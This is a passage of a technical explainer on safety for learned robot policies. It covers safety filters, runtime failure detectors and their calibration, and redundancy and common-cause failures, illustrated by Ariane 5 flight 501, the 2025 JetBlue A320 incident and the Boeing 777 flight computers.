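Mootz and colleagues also use conformal prediction to set the filter's threshold, so that the probability of accepting a new unsafe action is at most δ. This bound holds for any learned filter, but a poor one will reject more safe actions. As with forecasts of rule violations, a lower δ requires more data, here recorded unsafe actions that resemble those in service. The bound applies to each unsafe proposal, so if δ is 1% and a policy makes 100 such proposals in a shift, the filter could accept up to one of them on average. Rejecting an action helps only if the fallback keeps the robot safe, and in a latent filter the fallback is also learned.

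Engineers can keep part of the original proof by placing a conventional filter last. On the cart, a learned filter could first reduce jolts that might spill the load, and the barrier function could then check the result. The proof about the distance to people would still hold, but a hard correction by the barrier function might spill the load.

### When no permitted action exists

At h = 0, the cart's condition requires a deceleration of exactly b, the brakes' maximum. A permitted command therefore exists in every recoverable state, but only because h includes the braking distance. If the designers had used h = d − 0.5 instead, then at 1 m from the person and 2 m/s, h would be 0.5 m and falling at 2 m/s, while the condition with γ = 1 would let it fall at no more than 0.5 m/s. No command could satisfy the condition, because none can reduce the cart's speed instantly.

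Separate barriers can conflict. If the barrier for a person ahead requires the cart to brake at 1 m/s² or more, and the barrier for a vehicle close behind limits braking to 0.5 m/s², the filter has no solution. When this happens in Agarwal's implementation, the robot carries out the policy's original action, so the arm is unprotected for that step. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a filter that switches to a learned fallback policy when its search finds no safe action.

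Filters that only choose among the policy's own proposals often have no safe option. On one of Bolla's benchmarks, in 43% of the cases where the first proposal was unsafe, none of 64 proposals was safe. Bolla's filter could then lift the arm, either straight up or away from the nearest object. Trying only these two motions whenever the first proposal was unsafe came within 0.8 and 3.5 percentage points of the full filter's safety rate on two benchmarks. For that policy, a simple backup gave most of the benefit, although the test relied on an exact simulator to decide when to use it.

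### Robots that stall or lose their way

If the glass is directly between the gripper and its target, and the policy keeps commanding the arm straight ahead, the filter slows the gripper until it practically stops. The filter doesn't steer the gripper around the glass because that would change the command more. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the share of episodes that ended without a collision but with the task unfinished rose from 1.50% to 21.94%.

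Stricter filter settings can make a robot stall much more often. Nakamura and colleagues tried an alternative learned filter in the simulation with three blocks. Halving the allowed risk reduced failures from 28% to 22%, but raised the share of unfinished attempts from 4% to 70%.

The filter can also push the robot into states that are missing from the policy's training data. Huang and colleagues tested this on a real Franka arm with an obstacle in its direct path. They trained versions of π0.5 on equal numbers of demonstrations and ran 20 rollouts for each combination:

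| Demonstrations | Filter | Put sponge in basket | Close drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | Off | 30% | 45% |
| Direct paths | On | 5% | 5% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle in the way | On | 65% | 75% |
| Paths around obstacles | On | 75% | 90% |

The figures are task success rates. The arm hit the obstacle in every rollout without the filter and in none with it. With the filter alone, however, the arm rarely completed the task, and more varied demonstrations restored its performance. The filter reduced GR00T N1.5's performance less. With direct-path training, its success rate fell from 70% to 40% on the drawer task and rose slightly on the sponge task.

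Policies trained on varied demonstrations still needed the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for the sponge task, the two better-trained policies avoided collisions in only 80% and 65% of rollouts, and these rates fell to 50% and 35% with unfamiliar obstacles.

### Training a policy with its filter

Developers who use reinforcement learning can leave the filter on during training so that the policy learns to work with its corrections. In *FAITH* (2026), the policy's reward contains no safety term, and safety affects learning only through the filter's effect on the robot's motion. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses one filter for both training and deployment, and its policies learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

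*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) claims to prove that a policy trained with a safety filter can, in the long run, perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. In practice, a filter that refuses many safe actions may still rule out the best way to do a task.

A policy may also come to depend on its filter. If the filter always slows the cart in time during training, the policy may not learn to slow down for people. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that such a policy may perform poorly without the filter, but does not consider this a problem if the filter stays on. This is consistent with the safety proof, which holds for any command the policy gives.

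Real filters sometimes fail, however, so a policy that needs correcting more often will cause harm more often. The earlier cart example assumed that the policy needed stopping once in 100 hours. If a policy trained behind the filter needs stopping every hour, the same protection allows harm 100 times as often. Developers can discourage this reliance on the filter by penalising each correction during training. They can check for it by counting corrections per hour and by running the policy in simulation with the filter off.

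## Detecting failures for which no rule was written

A safety filter needs a measurable quantity to limit, such as the distance to a person. Most failures of a robot arm have no such quantity. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, show how one policy failed at a simple task, putting a square part on a peg. In some runs the gripper never picked the part up. In others the part slipped out, early or late, or ended up on the peg at an angle. To write rules for these failures, engineers would need software that tracks the part's position and tilt, and they would have to anticipate every failure. Stalled tasks are also hard to catch with a rule, because a short deadline causes false alarms and a long one delays detection.

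Researchers calculate a score at each step from signals that tend to change when a run goes wrong. Many detectors of this type learn only from successful runs, because failed runs can damage the robot and the next failure may not resemble any recorded one.

### Measuring a detector's performance

The detection rate is the share of failed runs that cause an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that do. Balanced accuracy averages the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm. A detector that always raises an alarm, or never does, gets 50%.

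Balanced accuracy gives a late alarm as much credit as an early one. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) therefore counts a detected failure as 1 − x if the alarm comes after a fraction x of the available time. A detector that catches every failure when 60% of the available time has passed, and raises no false alarms, has a time-weighted accuracy of (0.4 + 1)/2, or 0.70. A detector that raises an alarm at the first step of every run gets 0.50, because it also raises a false alarm on every successful run.

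### Sentinel: inconsistent actions and missing progress

A policy that is about to fail often changes its plan from one moment to the next. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel that measures this. It uses the overlap between action chunks:

1. The policy predicts a chunk of, say, 16 actions. The robot carries out eight of them, and the policy then predicts a new chunk. Both chunks contain actions for the same eight time steps.
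2. At each prediction, the program draws many chunks from the policy instead of one.
3. It calculates a statistical distance between the old and the new set of predictions for the shared time steps.
4. It adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

Drawing many chunks is necessary because the policies generate actions partly at random. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, two single predictions may disagree even when nothing is wrong, but two large sets will contain both routes in similar proportions.

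In one simulated task, two mobile robots had to close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of other sizes. The consistency score detected 99% of the failures and caused false alarms in 6% of the successful runs. It detected only 44% of failures in tests where the policy mostly failed in a steady way, for example by stalling or drifting off.

Sentinel therefore also sends a vision-language model a video of the run, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and prompts it to judge whether the robot is making progress. Adding this check raised the detection rate in the same tests from 44% to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. When Agia and colleagues gave GPT-4o a single image from the box task instead of a video, it classified every run as a failure, including the successful ones.

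GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so this check is useful only for failures that leave that much time, such as a stall.

Agia and colleagues also tested Sentinel on a real mobile robot that had to push a chair into place, with ten successful and ten failed runs:

| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time until detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
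| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Ten detections in ten failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate of only 74%.

Römer and colleagues later concluded that such running totals distinguish failed runs mainly by their length. A successful run ends when the robot finishes, while a failed one usually continues to the time limit, so its total keeps growing. In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, alarms from the consistency score nearly always came after an average successful run would have ended. A simple deadline could have caught those failures at about the same time.

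### FAIL-Detect: unfamiliar observations

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores in a framework called FAIL-Detect. Their own score, logpZO, measures how unusual the current observation is. They train a network on successful runs to turn camera features and joint positions into noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. The score is the squared distance from the centre of that distribution, which is small for familiar observations and tends to be large for unfamiliar ones.

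The tests covered four simulated tasks, some with the camera shifted up by 10 cm during the run, and a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. Of the scores tested, logpZO gave the best overall results. Balanced accuracy averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, but these averages use whichever score did best in each test, so engineers who have to choose one score in advance should expect less.

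The clearest advantage of logpZO over the consistency score is its speed. It took 0.04 s per step to calculate on the peg task, compared with 1.45 s for the consistency score, which needed 256 predicted chunks each time. The consistency score was too slow for the tests on the real robot.

In Xu and colleagues' examples, logpZO jumped as the square part slipped from the gripper and as two arms dropped a hammer while passing it between them. This suggests that the score reflects real events, but it also means that the alarm came when the hammer was already falling.

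### Setting the threshold

These detectors use conformal prediction, the technique that earlier gave forecasts of rule violations their error margins. In its simplest form, it sets a threshold as follows:

1. Engineers record n successful runs that the detector has not used for training.
2. They note the highest score in each run and sort these n values.
3. They choose the value at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the permitted false-alarm rate.

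With 50 runs and a 5% limit on false alarms, the position is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th smallest of the maximum scores. A new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places in the ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top two, and the probability of that is 2/51, or 3.9%. Using the 48th smallest score would raise the probability to 3/51, or 5.9%, which is over the limit.

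With 18 runs, the threshold would have to be the 19th smallest of 18 values, which doesn't exist. No finite threshold can guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate, so engineers need at least 19 successful runs. Tests on real robots often have fewer. Agia and colleagues set the threshold for the chair task from ten runs, and Römer and colleagues also used ten for each of their real tasks. The lowest false-alarm rate that ten runs can guarantee is 1 in 11, or 9.1%.

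Because the method uses the highest score in each run, the limit on false alarms applies to the whole run, however often the monitor checks the score. But the limit holds only on average over the sets of calibration runs that engineers might have recorded. For about 28% of sets of 50 runs, the true false-alarm rate would be above 5%.

A single threshold for the whole run can also be too lenient at the start, when scores are usually low. Xu and colleagues instead set the threshold at each moment to the average score at that moment plus a margin. They choose the margin so that a new successful run has the required probability of staying below the threshold from start to finish.

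None of this guarantees that the monitor will detect failures, because a monitor that never raises an alarm also stays within the 5% limit. Agia and colleagues point out that guaranteeing detection would require failed runs for calibration, and that the guarantee would apply only to similar failures.

The false-alarm limit also no longer holds when conditions change. Xu and colleagues started the folding task with the towel crumpled and a spatula next to it, and in the cleaning task they replaced the white and grey towels with a green one. With thresholds from the original conditions, some scores raised an alarm in every run, including the successful ones. Thresholds from successful runs under the new conditions worked better, but such runs are slow to collect because the policy seldom succeeds there. Xu and colleagues note that many of the successes were slow or jerky, so a user might want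 an alarm for some of them anyway.

### FIPER: two signals at once

An unfamiliar observation is harmless if the policy still produces the right actions. Römer and colleagues therefore built FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the observation is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain.

FIPER measures unfamiliarity with two small networks that receive the policy's encoding of the camera image. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first network's output on images from successful runs. The score is the size of the difference between their outputs, which is small for images similar to those from successful runs and usually larger for unfamiliar ones.

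FIPER measures uncertainty by drawing many action chunks from the policy and calculating their entropy, a measure of how widely the predictions spread over the possible values. Suppose the policy has two clear plans, so that five of ten predictions would move the gripper 10 cm to the left and five 10 cm to the right. Sorted into bins 2 cm wide, the predictions fill two bins, and the entropy is 1 bit. If the ten predictions are instead spread evenly from 9 cm left to 9 cm right, they fill ten bins, and the entropy is 3.3 bits. By standard deviation, the first case would look more uncertain, at 10 cm compared with 5.7 cm for the second.

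FIPER sums each score over only the most recent steps, so that a single odd image doesn't cause an alarm and the total doesn't grow with the length of the run.

Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. They averaged the results over permitted false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%:

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of detection |
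|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Curve for the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% of the time limit |
| Both signals | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both signals | Separate for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either signal | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either signal | Separate for each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |

FIPER achieves its best time-weighted accuracy, 0.65, with a separate threshold for each time step. The false-alarm guarantee does not cover this version because each threshold limits false alarms only at its own step, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows over the run.

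Even the two versions that the theory covers raised false alarms in more than 10% of successful runs. The tests included successful runs under changed conditions, for which the guarantee does not hold. Römer and colleagues also used one set of successful runs both to train the networks and to set the thresholds, although the proof strictly requires separate sets.

On average, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for the consistency score.

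### Reading progress from the policy's activations

When a VLA processes an image, it produces thousands of intermediate values, called activations. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses them to estimate how much of the task remains. It labels each moment of a successful run with the share of the run's duration that remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and fits a weighted sum of the activations to these labels by linear regression.

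During operation, the monitor compares the estimated fraction of the task remaining with the fraction expected at that time. If successful runs take 20 s on average, 0.25 of the task should remain after 15 s. If the estimate is 0.6, the robot is behind by 0.35, and the monitor raises an alarm when this gap exceeds the threshold.

The calculation takes 0.026 ms because the policy computes the activations anyway. Robometer, a vision-language model with four billion parameters that also estimates progress, takes 550 ms. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared both with SAFE, a 2025 detector that learns from the activations of failed as well as successful runs. They used 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of which failed. The table gives the share of failures that each monitor had detected by a given point in the run, at a false-alarm rate of 5%:

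| Monitor | Training uses failed runs | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | No | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, simple network | Yes | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, network with memory | Yes | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Yes | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Halfway through the run, each monitor had detected fewer than 40% of the failures. Some of the remaining failures may not have begun by then, so the table does not show how long each monitor took to detect a failure after it began.

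Progress Probes' late detections may again be partly due to the length of failed runs. The expected remaining share keeps falling after the average duration, and in the example it reaches −1 at 40 s. The difference is then 1 even if the estimate is 0, which means that the robot has finished.

On a real Franka arm, the monitor's performance varied widely between tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues report the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen moment after a failure higher than one without a failure. This probability was 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. They suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much. However, a probe trained on other tasks reached 0.84 on the beans, and each task had only 20 runs, so chance may also explain part of the difference.

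### Learning from failed runs

Developers already collect failed runs when they test a policy, and a detector can be trained on them, but a failed run consists mostly of normal behaviour. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it next to the bowl, a detector trained to treat every step of this run as a failure will also learn to raise alarms at good grasps. Labelling the exact moment of each failure by hand would avoid this but takes a lot of work.

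*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network with memory using only the outcome of each run. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run clearly above the highest in a successful run, wherever in the run it occurs. Within a failed run, it also pushes scores after the steepest rise to be higher on average than those before it. For OpenVLA, balanced accuracy was 19 percentage points higher with this method than with a failure label on every step.

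They also tested the method on a real xArm 6 arm controlled by π0.5. Some of the tasks were absent from the detector's training:

| Tasks | Hide-and-Seek, known tasks | Hide-and-Seek, new tasks | SAFE, known tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 96.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% | 79.7% |
| Kitchen | 96.8% | 97.2% | 78.4% | 87.8% |

These balanced accuracies are the highest of the tests described here, but they are averages over permitted false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. A robot that stopped in even 15% of its good runs would annoy most users.

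In simulation, Hide-and-Seek took 0.001 s per step and reached a balanced accuracy of 84.3%. A vision-language model that assessed the video took 2.3 s and reached 71.2%. Such models have become faster since Sentinel, but this one was still too slow to keep up with the motion it monitored.

### Predicting what an action will do

All these scores depend on what the robot has already seen or on what is happening inside the policy. An arm may be in a good position while the next chunk would push a cup off the table. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, describe a monitor that also evaluates the proposed chunk. It has two parts:

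- A detector compresses the current camera image into a short list of numbers and turns this list into a risk score. It learns from successful and failed runs. The target is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 in a failed one, so nobody has to mark when the failure began.
- A predictor takes the same list of numbers and the proposed actions and estimates what the list will be once the robot has carried them out. The detector's final stage then turns this estimate into a risk score.

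The monitor raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold. The predictor resembles the world models in latent safety filters, but it only warns and does not choose another action.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the predictor uses the actions by giving it action chunks from other runs of the same task. Its balanced accuracy fell from 76.4% to 66.5%, so the actions matter. However, this test does not show that the predictor can rank several possible actions from the same state. The learned models in Bolla's experiment did little better than guessing at such rankings.

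Liu and colleagues also compared several detectors on eight simulated two-armed tasks with π0.5. They measured the computing time separately, and the table gives the time that each monitor adds to the policy's own 67 ms. In the last column, 0% is the start of a failed run, and a missed failure counts as 100%:

| Monitor | Needs failed runs | Needs from the policy | Added time | Balanced accuracy | Average first alarm |
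|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score (Sentinel) | No | Many sampled chunks | 157 ms | 55.4% | 35% |
| logpZO (FAIL-Detect) | No | Encoded observations | 10 ms | 77.5% | 56% |
| FIPER | No | Many sampled chunks, encoded images | 158 ms | 81.5% | 49% |
| SAFE, simple network | Yes | Internal activations | None measurable | 66.8% | 61% |
| ReAP | Yes | The proposed chunk | 10 ms for the detector, 14 ms for the predictor | 78.5% | 31% |

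ReAP gave the earliest alarms here, and FIPER was the most accurate. The contrast was greater with OpenVLA on another set of tasks. FIPER's balanced accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 77.0% for ReAP, but its first alarm came on average after 81% of the run, compared with 33% for ReAP. An early average alarm time alone is little evidence that a detector works. The consistency score also raised alarms early, but its balanced accuracy was 55%, so the alarms hardly distinguished failed runs from successful ones.

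ReAP's detector does not need the policy, so it can check every new camera image while the robot is still carrying out a chunk. Monitors that rely on sampled chunks or activations can produce a new score only when the policy runs again.

On a real robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71.3% for folding cloth, 90.0% for stacking plates and 80.0% for picking up cubes.

In each of these papers, the new method has the best overall result, and older methods often do worse than in their original tests. Agia and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of over 90% for their consistency score on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block. Römer and colleagues reused the data from that task and measured 71%, but they used different settings and averaged over several thresholds. In the simulations by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the same score was no better than guessing. Published figures are therefore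 a reason to try a detector, but engineers should measure its accuracy again with their own policy and tasks.

### Changed images or real failures

Researchers usually provoke failures by changing the test conditions. This makes it hard to tell whether a detector recognises failures or merely the changes.

In the box task, suppose half the runs use familiar boxes, with 91% success, and half use boxes of unfamiliar sizes, with 41% success. A monitor that raised an alarm for every unfamiliar box and no others would detect 87% of the failures, with a balanced accuracy of 78%, without checking whether the box ends up closed.

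Agia and colleagues tested three detectors that compare camera images with those from successful runs, each using a different image encoder. When the boxes were unfamiliar, all three raised a false alarm in every successful run, while the consistency score did so in 7% of them.

Detectors can also become less accurate on new tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often a detector gives a failed run a higher score than a successful one. Between tasks used in training and other tasks, the rate fell from 90% to 63% for logpZO and from 87% to 66% for FIPER's image score, but stayed at about 90% for Progress Probes. Estimates of progress seem to transfer better between tasks than measures of familiarity, at least among the six simulated tasks tested.

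A detector can also make too little use of the images. Xu and colleagues observed that their learned scores sometimes relied on simple information such as whether the gripper was open. Such a score might miss a badly folded towel if the robot moved normally while folding it.

Testers can separate the two effects by reporting results for four groups of runs: successes and failures under familiar conditions, and successes and failures under changed ones. A useful detector gives higher scores to failures under familiar conditions than to successes under changed ones. Römer and colleagues found this order, on average, for both of FIPER's scores. In the earlier kitchen experiment with GR00T N1.5, dimming the light had no measurable effect on the policy's success, so testers could also check that dimming does not make a detector raise more alarms.

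### When failures are rare

Most of these tests contain far more failures than a robot in service should have, which makes alarms look more trustworthy than they will be.

Suppose a policy fails in 5% of 1,000 runs, and its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The monitor raises an alarm in 45 of the 50 failed runs and about 48 of the 950 successful ones. Although both rates look good, more than half of the alarms are false.

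The share of alarms that are false rises as the policy improves. If only 1% of 1,000 runs fail, the same monitor raises nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones. FIPER's most sensitive two-signal version has a 91% detection rate and a 35% false alarm rate. At those rates, it would raise about 46 correct alarms and 333 false ones if 5% of 1,000 runs failed.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but it misses more failures and requires more data. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, or about five in 1,000 runs, engineers would need at least 199 successful calibration runs.

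The detector also missed five failures, or one in ten, whereas the cart's protection was assumed to fail once in 100,000. That may be good enough when the failure is a dropped part or a badly folded towel. To protect people, the robot still needs its braking rule or safety filter, whatever the detector reports.

### Recovery after an alarm

After an alarm, a robot can stop, try again, switch to another method or call a person. How much this helps depends on both the recovery and the number of false alarms, because every false alarm interrupts a run that would have succeeded.

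In the example with 5% failures, suppose that trying again rescues 60% of the failures that the monitor detects, or 27 of 45. Suppose also that false alarms spoil 10% of the good runs they interrupt, or about five, perhaps because the robot puts an object down badly. The number of successes then rises from 950 to about 972. If false alarms spoiled half of the good runs they interrupted, they would spoil 24 and cancel most of the gain.

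Tests that only record alarms cannot show how many failures a timely intervention would have prevented. In the real-robot tests of ReAP, for instance, the alarms did not affect the robot's motion. Developers need a further test that compares runs in which the robot acts on the alarm with runs in which it does not.

Some failures are also easier to undo than others. A part that has slipped from the gripper is usually still on the table, so the robot can pick it up again. Spilled coffee beans need cleaning up, and a broken glass can't be repaired, so an alarm helps only if it comes before the damage. Even a simple second attempt may start from a position the demonstrations never covered, and the policy may fail again. Calling a person avoids this problem, but the operator in the example would have to respond 93 times in 1,000 runs, about half of them to false alarms.

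Recovery also becomes harder to justify as the policy improves. If 1% of runs fail, the monitor detects nine failures, and retrying rescues about five of them. But the same 10% of false alarms spoil good runs, which is about five of the 50, so recovery adds almost no successful runs.

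## Redundant backups and shared faults

If the cart has one distance sensor and one braking computer, the failure of either leaves people unprotected. The usual remedy is redundancy, adding parts that can do the same job. Redundancy helps most when the parts fail for separate reasons, but in a common-cause failure, one cause disables several parts at once. Such failures can also undermine the argument for verifying how a system fails, because that argument depends on the monitor and the backup controller not failing together with the policy.

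### Standby units and voting

In a hot standby arrangement, two units run at the same time but only one controls the machine. When a detector identifies a failure in the active unit, the system switches to the other, which already has current data. Suppose each unit fails during a mission with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent and the detector is perfect, the system fails only when both units fail, which has probability 0.01², or 0.0001. If the detector misses 5% of the active unit's failures, the probability of system failure rises to about 0.0006, of which missed failures account for 0.0005.

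Two-out-of-three voting works without a separate detector. Three units measure or calculate the same quantity, and a voter takes the majority or, for numbers, the middle value. If three scanners report 2.1 m, 2.2 m and a faulty 9.0 m, the voter uses 2.2 m. Voting fails when at least two units fail. If each unit fails independently with probability p, this happens with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is about 0.0003 for p = 0.01.

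Voting on policies' commands is riskier than voting on measurements, because several different commands can be right. Suppose three policies control a cart that is approaching a pallet. One steers 20° to the left, another steers 20° to the right, and the third has failed and drives straight on. If the vote selects the middle value, the cart drives straight into the pallet.

Dissimilar redundancy uses units of different designs, such as separately written programs or sensors that rely on different physical effects, so that a design fault in one is less likely to appear in the others. It costs more, and because the units' outputs rarely match exactly, the voter needs a tolerance wide enough to avoid rejecting healthy units but narrow enough to avoid accepting faulty ones.

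### The arithmetic of shared failures

Now suppose that a tenth of each unit's failures come from causes that disable all the units together. These shared causes have a probability of 0.001, however many units there are. Each unit's other failures have a probability of 0.009, and voting reduces their contribution to 0.00024. The three-unit system therefore fails with a probability of about 0.0012, and shared causes account for four-fifths of that.

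| Arrangement | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| Three out of five | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |

Going from three units to five makes failure about 30 times less likely if the units fail independently, but it removes less than a fifth of the risk if they share causes of failure. Eliminating half of the shared causes would help more, lowering the probability of failure with three units to about 0.0007.

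The same calculation applies to a policy and its protection. In the earlier cart example, the policy needed stopping once in 100 hours and the protection failed once in 100,000 such situations, so harm occurred once in 10 million hours. If one in 100 of those situations has a cause that also disables the protection, harm occurs about once in 10,000 hours.

Redundant units can share a power supply, a sensor, a maintenance mistake or a design. Copies of the same program share every programming fault. Running them on separate computers protects against a broken chip, but if both copies receive an input that triggers a fault, they make the same error at almost the same moment.

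### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in this way on 4 June 1996. It had two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was on hot standby. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, gives the inquiry board's account of the failure:

1. The units ran software that aligns them before launch. It kept running after lift-off, a feature that helped Ariane 4 recover from late holds in the countdown but had no use on Ariane 5.
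2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. At 36.7 seconds after the main engine's ignition command, a number related to this velocity became too large for the integer format into which the software was converting it.
3. The conversion had no protection against such a value, and the error shut down the standby unit's computer.
4. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.
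5. The active unit had sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer turned the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

The developers had identified seven variables for which this type of conversion could fail, but they protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small enough. That reasoning held for this variable on Ariane 4's trajectory, but nobody had checked it against Ariane 5's.

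The specification required a unit to report any software exception, store the details and shut down its processor. This makes sense when a chip breaks, because a healthy standby can take over. But the standby had the same software and the same input, so both units shut down although their hardware worked. If the units had failed independently, each with probability 0.001 per flight, both would have failed together once in a million flights, but on this trajectory both were certain to fail.

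The board criticised the programme's bias towards random failures and its view that software is correct until shown to be faulty. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until shown to be correct, and that sensors should never stop sending their best estimate. Continuing to send data would have suited flight 501, where the calculation that failed served no purpose. On a robot, a best estimate is useful only if it is flagged to the receiving program as possibly wrong. The cart's braking computer, for instance, should not treat the last distance from a failed scanner as current.

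### The A320's elevator and aileron computers

A more recent aviation case shows how long it can take to establish whether a fault was random or part of the design. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) account reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025).

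The aircraft's elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs, control the surfaces that make it pitch and roll. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), reports that the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that the event likely occurred during a switchover between ELACs.

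On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive that required airlines to replace or modify ELACs with software version L104 before the next flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) superseded it in July 2026, keeping the requirement but accepting a wider range of replacements. The new directive calls an ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and warns that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. In a separate notice, EASA attributes the problem to a susceptibility introduced by a software update. The NTSB account also mentions a concern with the software's design, based on Airbus's preliminary assessment, and describes the investigation as ongoing.

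None of these documents names a physical trigger. The widely known explanation comes from Airbus (2025), which announced on the day of the emergency directive that intense solar radiation may corrupt flight-control data. Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, call the word "intense" puzzling, because radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal that day. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian solar research centre, describes a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory as the most plausible cause. Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot fault during ELAC switchovers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The investigators have published no finding on either the cosmic ray or the recurring fault.

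Particle strikes are random and would normally affect only one computer at a time, so a second computer helps even if it runs the same software. But if a particle did flip a bit, every computer with L104 would have been vulnerable to the same error, and SIDC puts the number of recalled aircraft at about 6,000. If the BEA's preliminary account is also right, the aircraft pitched down while one computer was handing over to another. Engineers therefore need to check whether the handover itself could cause harm, as well as examining the unit that takes over.

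Software can also protect its data within a single computer. In a mailing-list message, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Daniels (2025) describes his work on the landing gear system of the Airbus A380, whose software kept three copies of critical data, one with every bit inverted. The value 0110 would be stored as 0110, 0110 and 1001. If a particle changes the first copy to 0111, the second copy and the re-inverted third still agree on 0110, and the software can restore the first. The inversion also exposes some shared faults. If something set all three copies to 0000, the third would read as 1111, and the mismatch would reveal the fault, although a majority vote would choose the wrong value. Daniels guesses that L104's developers added a function without protecting its data.

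### The Boeing 777's dissimilar computers

The Boeing 777 uses dissimilar hardware to protect against design faults in processors, as Boeing's Y. C. Yeh described in *Triple-Triple Redundant 777 Primary Flight Computer* (1996). Each of its three primary flight computers has three processing lanes, which use processors from different manufacturers. In each computer, one lane issues commands while the others monitor it. The computers also compare their results and use the middle value, so if they calculate 2.0°, 2.1° and 9.0° for a control surface, the aircraft uses 2.1°.

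The lanes also use different compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for the processor, but the source code is the same. A fault in one processor or compiler should therefore affect only one lane in each computer, whereas a mistake in the source code or the requirements could affect all nine lanes. Boeing had planned to use three separate programming teams, but they had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they no longer worked independently.

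The aircraft's simpler control modes provide some protection against such a mistake. The flight computers can switch from the complex normal control laws to the secondary ones, which Sha traces to the Boeing 747. Four actuator control units sit below the computers, and FlightGlobal describes them as primarily analogue. In direct mode, these units pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces without using the flight computers. The pilot loses the computers' protection against extreme manoeuvres but keeps control. This arrangement is closer to Simplex than to voting, because the simpler modes do less than the normal one and so have fewer places for a design fault.

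### Programs written independently

Boeing's abandoned plan is an example of N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voter compares the results. The expected benefit of this method depends on how rarely the programs fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

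Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities separately write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before they accepted it. They then ran all 27 on one million further test cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

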